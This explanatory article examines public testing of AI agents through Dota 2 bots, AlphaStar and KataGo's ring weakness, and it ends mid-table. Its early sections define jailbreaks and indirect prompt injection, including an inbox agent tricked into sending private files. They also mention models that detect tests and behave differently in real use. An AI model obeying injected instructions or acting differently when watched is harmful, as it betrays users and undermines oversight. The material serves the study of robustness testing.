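# Using the public to find failures in superhuman AI agents

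## What does it mean to use the public as a tester?

In August 2017, OpenAI brought a bot that played the video game Dota 2 to a tournament and, according to *More on Dota 2* (2017), let players try to beat it "by any means possible". The bot had just defeated several leading professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. The players at the tournament played more than 1,000 games against it and found repeatable ways to win.

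The bot's makers had tested it against increasingly skilled players, from a low-ranked one in May to top professionals in August, but members of the public still found weaknesses in it. Losing a game does little harm, but AI agents now read email, browse websites and write code on people's behalf, and when they fail they can leak private data or run malicious software. Can developers use the public in the same way to find weaknesses in these agents, and how far should anyone trust the result?

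The 2017 bot was a superhuman agent, an AI system that beats the best humans at a task under ordinary conditions. A superhuman agent may still have weaknesses. An exploit is a repeatable strategy that beats a system by using one of them.

### Red teaming, internal testing and public testing

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. The term comes from military and cybersecurity practice, where it covered efforts to uncover problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system", according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". People often use the term for all AI testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a Georgetown University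 research centre, calls that usage misleading because red teaming is one phase of a broader process.

Internal testing is everything a developer does to find failures before release, including work by outside testers it invites under contract. OpenAI has used such testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and calls the practice external red teaming, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It still counts as internal testing because the developer picks the testers.

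Public testing means finding failures by letting people the developer did not select play against, attack or use the system. Expertise doesn't matter, so a professional hacker who enters an open contest is a member of the public, but a schoolteacher whom the company recruits for a study is not. Members of the public may also take part for different reasons. *Experimental Publics*, which draws on interviews with 28 red-teaming practitioners, distinguishes feedback used to improve a system from feedback that forms part of democratic oversight. A developer that wants to know how its agent fails is looking for the first kind. The two kinds can differ, since people may object to a system that works exactly as its developer intended.

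### Four ways to let the public in

In open play, anyone may play against an agent, usually for a limited time. OpenAI did this in April 2019 with OpenAI Five, a team of bots that had just beaten the Dota 2 world champions. For four days anyone who registered could play with or against it, and a public leaderboard recorded every result. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to research how exploitable the system was.

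In a public contest, anyone may attack a system for a limited time, usually for prizes. The attacks take place in a sandbox, an isolated setting where a successful attack harms nobody. The security company Gray Swan ran one such contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model. A bug bounty, by contrast, is a standing offer to pay for reported failures. Some bounties are open to everyone, while others are by invitation only, which makes them similar to internal testing.

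In a public launch, the developer releases a system as a product that anyone can use, but still runs it. Most users do not think of themselves as testers. An open-weight release goes further. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone can run, inspect and alter the model.

| | Who takes part | What access they get | What motivates them | Who sees the results | Can the developer withdraw access? |
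|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open play | Anyone who turns up or registers | Games against the running agent | Fun, pride, a place on the leaderboard | The developer, and everyone if the scores are public | Yes, by ending the event |
| Contest or bounty | Anyone who enters; for some bounties, only invited people | A sandboxed copy in a contest; often the real product in a bounty | Money and reputation | The organiser and its partners first; others if they publish | Yes, by closing the contest or the offer |
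| Public launch | Anyone who signs up, mostly ordinary users | The product with its safeguards on | Getting something done; for a few, curiosity or malice | The developer through its monitoring; the public when users post what they saw | Yes, though earlier harm remains |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | The parameters themselves, with the freedom to change them | Research, cheap products, independence; for a few, misuse | Whoever ran the test; the developer learns what people choose to tell | No, because copies stay in circulation |

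Open-weight release differs sharply from the rest in the last column. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says the company keeps its strongest models on its own servers partly so that it can monitor for misuse and act on it. Nobody has that control once a model's parameters are published. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarizes a 2026 international review, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

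### Attacks and safeguards

A game bot fails when it loses, whereas a language model's failure usually means that it does something its developer tried to prevent. People now use a small set of terms to talk about this second kind of failure.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might get the model to write a scam email that it refuses to write when asked plainly. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, so the same user could also get malware and weapons advice with the same trick. CAISI uses "universal" a little differently, for families of attacks that carried over from one model or scenario to another.

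Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker make an agent act against its user without access to the user's conversation. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an agent sorting someone's inbox could open a stranger's message and follow instructions in it to send the stranger private files, even though the user has done nothing unusual.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, such as a request for help making a poison. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a nursing student's question about how to treat poisoning. A developer can always stop more attacks by blocking more requests and answers, but this also produces more false positives. If a test counts only successful attacks, the extra blocking will look like progress.

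### Why a crowd might find more

Some of the advantage of using the public comes from the number of attempts. If a weakness appears with probability p in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a weakness that appears once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is about 10 per cent with 1,000 attempts. With the 250,000 attempts of the Gray Swan contest, seeing it is practically certain. But real attempts are not independent, because one person tends to return to the same few ideas, so the number of people matters as well as the number of attempts.

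*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined this with data from 35 public bug bounties for ordinary software. In its model, each discovery makes the same person's next one less likely: P(k+1) = β · P(k), with β below 1. If β were one half, the chances would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so one person could expect to find at most two bugs, however long they searched. Yet the total number of bugs found in a programme rose faster than the number of researchers who joined it. The paper interprets this as support for an older theory that every tester has a distinct mix of skills and mindset, and so puts the software into conditions that nobody else has created. This evidence calls for some caution, because the programmes that draw the most people may also have the most bugs left to find.

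Varied habits matter more when the developer does not know what to look for. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the common criticism that in-house teams know too much about the system, work from the developer's own list of harms, and have members who are too alike. People without training in attacking AI systems can help here. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that they reveal "off-label" uses that experts do not anticipate, including failures in other languages and cultures.

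Outsiders also have different incentives from employees. An employee has a launch date and a list to get through, while a contestant may need only one spectacular success. Money and reputation attract outsiders, but can also draw them away. In the bounty data, the rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 after a programme opened, so the rate in the tenth week was about two fifths of the rate in the first. This was partly because researchers moved on to newer programmes. The public's attention is therefore strongest at the start, and a developer cannot count on keeping it.

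The public also uses AI systems under conditions that internal tests may not reproduce. NIST's guidance on generative AI warns that laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, where people use these systems in very different settings and small changes of wording alter the answer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the applications and social settings around it. Reviewing the two years after it opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that actual misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Some newer models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. When a model does this, more internal testing of the same kind shows how it behaves in tests, but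 not necessarily how it behaves in real use.

### The argument for gradual deployment, and who bears the risk

OpenAI has turned these considerations into a policy. In 2023 it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it therefore releases systems to a gradually widening group of people and improves them as it learns. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, calls this iterative deployment and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Its reasoning is that if AI improves in small steps, each system will resemble the next, so the lessons of today's failures will still apply tomorrow, and society will have time to adapt.

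In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit that description. OpenAI concedes part of this in its post, saying that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future models may have to stay in controlled settings or go only to trusted users.

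The other, moral objection is that users carry the risk while the company learns. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, accepted iterative deployment but feared that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that worried staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release. A similar concern arose earlier in open-source software. Eric Raymond's slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" is the usual motto for this kind of testing. In a passage that Microsoft reproduces, he acknowledged that the method risked unstable code and "user-base burnout".

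We may still learn things from real use that we cannot learn in a laboratory. These objections are about who should bear the harm when a system fails, and they apply much more strongly to a public launch than to a game or a sandboxed contest, where a failure injures nobody.

Staged release is the usual compromise, in which the developer widens access step by step and can stop or go back at any point. It applies to a single model, whereas iterative deployment involves a succession of models. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, first as a demonstration for selected news outlets, then in a partial version, and in full months later. It took this approach again in June 2026, when it previewed its GPT-5.6 models and justified a phased release by saying that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". That September it limited GPT-6 Astra at first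 to businesses so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported.

### Ordinary failure and forced failure

Arguments about whether an AI system is safe enough often confuse how often it fails in ordinary use with whether a determined attacker can make it fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is consistent performance under the conditions the system was designed for, from robustness, which is safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to cause harm.

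An ordinary failure rate is an average over what users actually do, so a fault that appears only in bizarre situations barely affects it. An attacker deliberately looks for those situations. The 2017 bot could beat top professionals and still lose to a trick because strong players, playing normally, seldom created the situations the trick relied on.

Developers and contest organisers usually report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. This rate depends on who attacked, how hard they tried and how many tries they had, so it should not be mistaken for a failure rate for users. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 7 per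 cent would produce that result. Once an attacker has a repeatable exploit, the old average is a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

The forms of public testing measure different things. A contest is good evidence of whether people can deliberately make a system fail, but poor evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use, since hardly anyone in a contest behaves like a customer. A launch puts the system before real customers, but shows how well it resists skilled attackers only if some of them try it and the developer notices. NIST (2025) treated ordinary use and deliberate attack separately in a pilot evaluation that combined model tests, red teaming and field testing, in which people use a system much as they would in practice. For an agent that suggests recipes, the failure rate in ordinary use may be all that matters. Resistance to attack also matters for an agent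 that can move money, because strangers have a reason to look for an input that makes it fail.

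## What did the public find when it played against game bots?

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 bots mainly through self-play, in which an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. At the start it acts more or less at random. After each batch of games, the training software adjusts the agent's parameters to make choices that led to wins more likely. The copies improve along with it, so the agent always has an opponent of about its own strength and needs no human teacher. But it learns to handle only what its copies do. If no copy ever buys a certain item, the agent never faces an opponent who carries it in training, and it can go on misjudging such opponents without losing any training games.

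Self-play can also produce cycles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of agent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An agent that trains only against its latest version may then forget how to beat older ones. To address this, OpenAI had its later team of bots play a fifth of their training games against past versions, and randomly varied the characters, their starting strength and the items they carried (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This widens the range of situations an agent meets in training, but people still decide what to vary and can leave out something that matters.

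### The one-against-one bot of 2017

A normal game of Dota 2 has two teams of five players. Each player controls a hero, a character with special abilities, and each team also has a stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. The 2017 bot played a simpler one-on-one version, in which a player could win by destroying the opponent's first tower or killing the opposing hero twice.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played professionals during the week of The International, the game's world championship. On Monday, 7 August, it beat Blitz and CC&C 3–0 each and Pajkatt 2–1. Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early and then luring the bot into a fight. OpenAI explained that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played anyone with an early wand. Staff had approved a few dozen sets of items for the bots to use in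 training, but not this one, so they added it.

On Wednesday a new version beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0. On Thursday a newer one beat Sumail, the leading one-on-one specialist, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. But when Sumail tried Wednesday's version, he won two games out of three. The 10–0 result against one top professional was therefore little evidence of how the bot would do against another. On Friday the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0.

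Staff had also found a problem themselves that week, when the version they tested on Wednesday lost a lot of health at the start of each game. They considered going back to an older version. The bot had learned to bait its copies into attacking, and more self-play solved the problem because the copies learned to counter the bait. Unlike the baiting, Pajkatt's early wand never came up in games between copies, so the bot needed a human to show it.

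Valve, the game's publisher, offered 50 decorative costumes to people at the tournament who could beat the bot. Dot Esports reported that non-professional players had won all 50 by the end of the day. OpenAI saw three kinds of successful exploit. Some players repeatedly lured creeps as soon as the creeps appeared, until dozens were following them around the map and the bot's tower eventually fell. Others bought two items that made them much faster than the bot early on and used that speed to get a quick first kill, after which they needed only one more kill to win. A few killed the bot at the start of the game by landing several of their hero's ranged attacks in a short time.

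That last method took a lot of skill. The players who managed it were rated 6,000 to 7,000, at a time when 99.99 per cent of players were below 7,500. It looks more like outplaying the bot than tricking it. The creep method is a purer exploit, since it hardly involves fighting the bot at all. One of the prize winners, quoted by htxt (2017), said the general strategy was to take the first tower. People had noticed that they could win under the rules without outplaying the bot at what it did best.

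OpenAI thought it could fix all three problems the way it had fixed Pajkatt's, by adding the missing situations to training. It did not think this would work for the full game with teams of five, where such oddities are a normal part of play and a bot must cope with "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". This seems right, because a developer can add a situation to training once somebody has shown that it matters, but nobody knows how many more need to be added.

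The event showed that people could find exploits quickly, but not how often a visitor would win, because OpenAI's account does not give the number of games the bot lost to visitors.

### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI Five, the team of bots that followed, won a best-of-three match in early August 2018 against a strong team that included four former or current professionals. The humans won the third game after the audience deliberately picked awkward heroes for the bots (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month the bots lost to several professional teams. OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* (2018) concluded that the bots needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last behaviour that programmers had written by hand.

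By the following spring the bots looked much stronger. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches includes twelve games against four professional teams between October 2018 and April 2019, all won by the bots. The last two were against the world champions, OG, who tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses and failed, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. But a bot that loses one game in a hundred would still win twelve in a row 89 per cent of the time.

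N0tail, an OG player, thought his team had simply not played enough games. In an interview that Irpan quoted shortly before Arena, the public event of April 2019, N0tail said OG would certainly win one game out of five, and with 50 games would start winning "very very reliably". Irpan expected the public to find a simple exploit because so many people would try, which he thought would matter more than their skill. OpenAI said it had known that clever strategies would beat its one-against-one bot, but did not know how far this was true of its team of bots.

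Berner and colleagues counted 3,193 teams and 7,257 competitive games at Arena. The bots lost 42 of the games (0.6 per cent), to 29 teams.

This figure depends on how one counts unfinished games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 games, some of them right after choosing heroes, before play began, and OpenAI counted every one as a win for the bots. Without those games, the bots lost 42 of 4,117, or about 1.0 per cent. The true rate was probably between the two figures. Many of the people who quit were losing, so leaving their games out makes the bots look slightly weaker than they were, but a game that ended at hero selection gives no evidence of how the bots would have played it.

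Press reports sometimes mixed these counts up. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* paired the 99.4 per cent win rate with 4,075 wins, but that count excludes abandoned games, and the win rate without them was 99.0 per cent. The total of 7,215 wins in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) agrees with OpenAI's paper. Engadget also quoted an OpenAI announcement of 30,937 human players, whereas the paper thanks 39,356. Whichever is correct, it is not the number of people who tried to beat the bots, because 3,193 teams of five make at most about 16,000 people. The rest must have played only in the cooperative mode, with bots as teammates.

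The first human win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event. ONE Esports reported that the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and also mentioned allegations of cheating by human players. If the bots' chance of losing had been the same in every game, at the weekend's average rate, their first loss would have come after about 170 games on average, with a 7 per cent chance of it taking as long as it did. This is weak evidence that human teams did better later on. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord throughout the weekend, which would explain an improvement, but strong teams may also have arrived late.

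One team won ten games in a row, which was almost a quarter of all the human wins. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them beat the bots exactly once. According to GamesBeat, the 115 people on the winning teams had an average rating of 6,500, and 63 per cent of them held the game's highest rank. Irpan was right that somebody would find a strategy that worked, but skill mattered more than he had expected.

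Luck may play a large part in a single win, but it can't explain ten in a row. A team with a 1 per cent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row once in 10^20 attempts. Even with a 24 per cent chance, which is how often the teams with at least one win beat the bots, this would happen less than once in a million attempts. The team that won ten in a row used an exploit. According to ONE Esports, its players spread out and attacked buildings in different parts of the map, avoided large fights, and used invisibility to escape. The bots did not handle invisibility well and were slow to defend their main building.

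The bots relied heavily on large group battles, and Berner and colleagues report that early versions fell far behind when opponents avoided fighting them. During training the bots had also developed a habit of moving as a group of five. OpenAI tried to break this habit by assigning heroes at random to different parts of the map, but a later experiment showed that this made little difference. A team that refused to fight and attacked in several places at once therefore worked against the way the bots usually played.

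Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that beat bots written by human programmers. His claim is fair, because the winning strategy needed five good players working together. But one team did beat the bots consistently, which OpenAI had set out to learn whether anyone could do.

OpenAI did not repair the weakness and invite people back. During the event, staff explained in a Reddit question session hosted by nadipity, a member of the Dota team, that every new version of the game would require more training and that they wanted to turn to research. They did train another version from scratch that May and June, and it won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. The new version was therefore stronger, but those games did not test it against the ten-win strategy, which OpenAI Five did not use.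 The public had also tested OpenAI Five for only four days, in a reduced game with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. With more time, players might have found other exploits, although people played against Go programs for years without finding a fatal weakness in them.

### AlphaStar and the anonymous games

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player picks one of three races and builds a base and an army. In December 2018 it beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in private matches. When DeepMind announced these results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game live and won.

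This time he played a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as a person does, whereas the earlier agents had seen all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the prototype was trained for only seven days. Its rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard was above 7,000, higher than either professional's. MaNa still found and exploited what Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) calls a "blatant failure" in how the prototype managed its units.

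Korzekwa suspected that the earlier agents did not have the same kind of flaw, and put the loss down mainly to the camera and the short training. It is hard to be sure, because the two professionals had faced a different agent in each of the eleven games. If MaNa had noticed a bad habit in one agent, the next might not have shared it. Changing agents made the ten private wins a more impressive display of varied play, but a poor test of whether a person could learn to beat any one of those agents.

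DeepMind looked for exploits during training, using a kind of automated red teaming. For the final version, it ran a league of agents that included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents also trained more often against opponents they were less likely to beat. If x is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the software picked that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time, and one it always beats never comes up.

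The league grew to almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents, which suggests that the main agents had become much harder to beat with a specialised strategy. But all the agents started by imitating the same collection of human games. Exploiters could move away from the habits they learned from those games, but a person with a strange idea might start somewhere else.

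In July 2019, DeepMind began entering AlphaStar in the game's public online rankings in Europe. Players could choose whether to take part, and most did, but they did not know when they were facing AlphaStar because it used anonymous accounts. For each race, an early version trained only to imitate humans played 30 games, a version from midway through league training played 60, and the final version played 30. The final version reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players.

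AlphaStar played anonymously, which made the matches a good test of its strength in ordinary play. Opponents played as they would against a person, so its rating meant roughly what a human's would. If they had known they were facing an AI, some might have given up early, as many did in Arena, and others might have spent the game trying out tricks. Even without this difference, the results of the two events would not be comparable, because the ranking system matched AlphaStar with players near its own level, while Arena was open to anyone.

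Because AlphaStar played anonymously, nobody could investigate it properly. To develop an exploit, a player needs to suspect a weakness, meet the same opponent again and see whether the trick still works. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions did not directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with exploitation under repeated play. They stopped the midway test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had identified it after 50 games, and used several accounts in the final round partly to avoid this. Korzekwa describes players posting recordings of games in which they believed they had met AlphaStar. These attempts to identify it would have been useful in a search for exploits, but they interfered with what DeepMind was trying to measure.

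### What open play added to expert testing

Staff already knew about many of OpenAI Five's faults before Arena. In the Reddit session they said that the bots would put several wards, items that reveal part of the map, in the same place, and that they had only a theory about why. Programmers still decided what the bots bought. The team had tried letting the bots learn to swap items themselves, but training became unstable, so the team went back to a script before the match against OG. ONE Esports reported that Brockman called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training". A player pointed out that the bots walked into certain dangerous areas because they could not see them, and a member of the team agreed.

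Professionals were also efficient at finding faults. Pajkatt needed three games to find one that OpenAI had missed. Sumail noticed that the 2017 bot had learned to attack from outside its opponent's view, which kept the opponent's wand from charging. OpenAI's staff had not known about that rule. After two games, N0tail suspected that OpenAI Five had weaknesses in how it handled vision. But the professionals had little time with the bots. The professional matches OpenAI listed for that week in 2017 total 30 games, compared with more than 1,000 for the public.

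In the 2017 Dota 2 event, the public found new exploits in a bot that leading professionals could hardly beat. In the 2019 event, it added less to the list of known faults and did more to show which of them could make the bots lose a game. OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions despite its odd wards and scripted purchases, so its makers had reason to think such faults were minor. A team needed repeated games against the same bots to show that avoiding fights, attacking in several places and using invisibility could beat them ten times in a row.

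## Why did years of public play miss a fatal weakness in Go programs?

The public played against OpenAI Five for four days, but they played against KataGo, a Go program, for more than three years before anyone showed how to beat it reliably. KataGo's creator, David Wu, released it with open weights in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) then described a program that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even though amateurs could easily beat that program.

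Early tests of KataGo measured its strength against other programs. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a 19-day training run on at most 28 GPUs made KataGo as strong as Facebook's ELF OpenGo, using about a fiftieth of the computation. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Later versions of KataGo were much stronger.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap.

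KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already superhuman with 128 visits per move.

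### Training an opponent for one program

The team trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but did not use its parameters. Anyone who can run a Go program on their own computer has this much access, even if the developer keeps the parameters secret.

The adversary began with a random network and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the team first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version or one that searched more. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the team wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

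It also used KataGo's network in its search. From a position x, KataGo's ordinary search explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions that the search has examined after that move, π(c) is the probability that the network gives the move, S is the number of positions examined so far, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has hardly tried. KataGo applies the same rule from the other side on the opponent's turns, so it assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as it does. The adversary's search used the rule only on its own turns, and on KataGo's turns it drew a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. It could therefore find bad moves that KataGo would answer with worse ones, whereas an ordinary search looks for moves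 that work against good replies.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Go players were unimpressed, and one recalled in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, that this version of the research had received harsh words, mostly deserved.

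Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary against this patched version. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary won all 1,000 games when unpatched KataGo played without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. More search helped, but in five positions from lost games KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

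### The cyclic weakness

The new adversary won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones. The adversary placed a small group in an area KataGo controlled, KataGo surrounded that group, and the adversary then surrounded the ring from outside. A weak human player would have seen that the ring was in danger. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often only one move before.

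Wu thinks KataGo had learned a faulty way of counting liberties. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he suggested that the network passes a count of liberties from each stone to its neighbours, adding to it along the way. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because the count stops at the end of each branch. In a ring, the count can go round and include the same liberties again. For example, a ring with four liberties might be counted as having eight, so KataGo might play elsewhere instead of defending it.

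Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. He was more than 70 per cent confident that his explanation was broadly right. He also estimated that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games. The faulty method would therefore have worked almost every time in self-play, so training would have done little to correct it.

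The adversary played badly, so a person who saved the ring was left with a weak opponent. When Wang and colleagues let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and finished with a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It had trained only against KataGo, so it had never needed to defend itself against someone who noticed the trap. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* observed that it often blundered several times even after reaching a winning position, because KataGo was unlikely to punish the mistakes.

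### People learned to do it too

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of these matches, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine captured the ring in the other game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a top professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

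Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These rates are low, but a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top human would be rated in the world's top 250, whereas this adversary lost to novices. Other people later used the ring strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. An attacker can therefore practise on a program that anyone can download and use what they learn against a closed-source one.

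Ordinary players could also work out the idea once they had seen it. In the Online Go Server thread, they studied the published games and described the pattern to each other. One got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still lost the game. Another beat a KataGo bot that was making only 50 visits per move.

### Had nobody noticed before?

Wang and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. That seems correct, but at least one person already knew that Go programs misjudged rings. In a forum post that luigi quoted in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu said he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and found that they had "tons of trouble with cyclic groups". He thought the new part was that someone had automated a bot to play for such positions.

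Developers had thus seen the fault without learning that it could decide games, as had happened with some of OpenAI Five's odd habits.

Developers had already dealt with some weaknesses that come up more often. For example, Go programs have trouble with ladders, long chases across the board that every beginner learns to read, so Wu gave KataGo separate code to read them. He also added many variations of one notoriously complicated opening to its training. Large rings were too rare in normal play to attract the same attention.

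The main obstacle was probably recognizing and reproducing the weakness, not the number of games. If a large ring appears in one game in 1,000, a million games would contain about 1,000 of them. But many of those rings would be safe, and KataGo would often be far enough ahead to win after losing one. A player who did capture a ring and win might have put it down to luck. Even a player who suspected a weakness would have needed a way to make KataGo form vulnerable rings repeatedly.

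People who used KataGo to improve their play would also have learned to avoid moves like the adversary's. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. The adversary kept making such moves because they eventually led to wins.

Open play gives people a limited number of games against a running program. With their own copy of KataGo, the researchers could play as many training games as their computing resources allowed, go back to older versions, and check the network's evaluation of any position they invented. They also examined the network's internals by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke a ring, and found large differences in a few parts of its 26th layer.

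A developer can also train an adversary before release, without help from the public. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program. That attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica did no search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. KataGo's open weights let people who wanted to try such an attack do so without the developer having to think of it first.

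### Repairing KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, which he selected by hand from the adversary's games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after 1,155 more GPU-days of training, a new version of the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

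Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

The first was Wu's own, to which he had added more positions as players found new kinds of rings. KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, but training that adversary further, with 8 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, raised its win rate from zero to 92 per cent. Another adversary learned an unrelated trick, which the researchers called the gift attack. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this adversary took 6 per cent as much computation as training its victim.

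The second defence was nine rounds of training, in which the team trained KataGo against the adversary and then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but remained vulnerable to new ones. The last adversary in the series used only 26 per cent as much computation as its victim.

The third defence tested Wu's idea that the type of network might cause the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Wu may still be right that rings were too rare in training.

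| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
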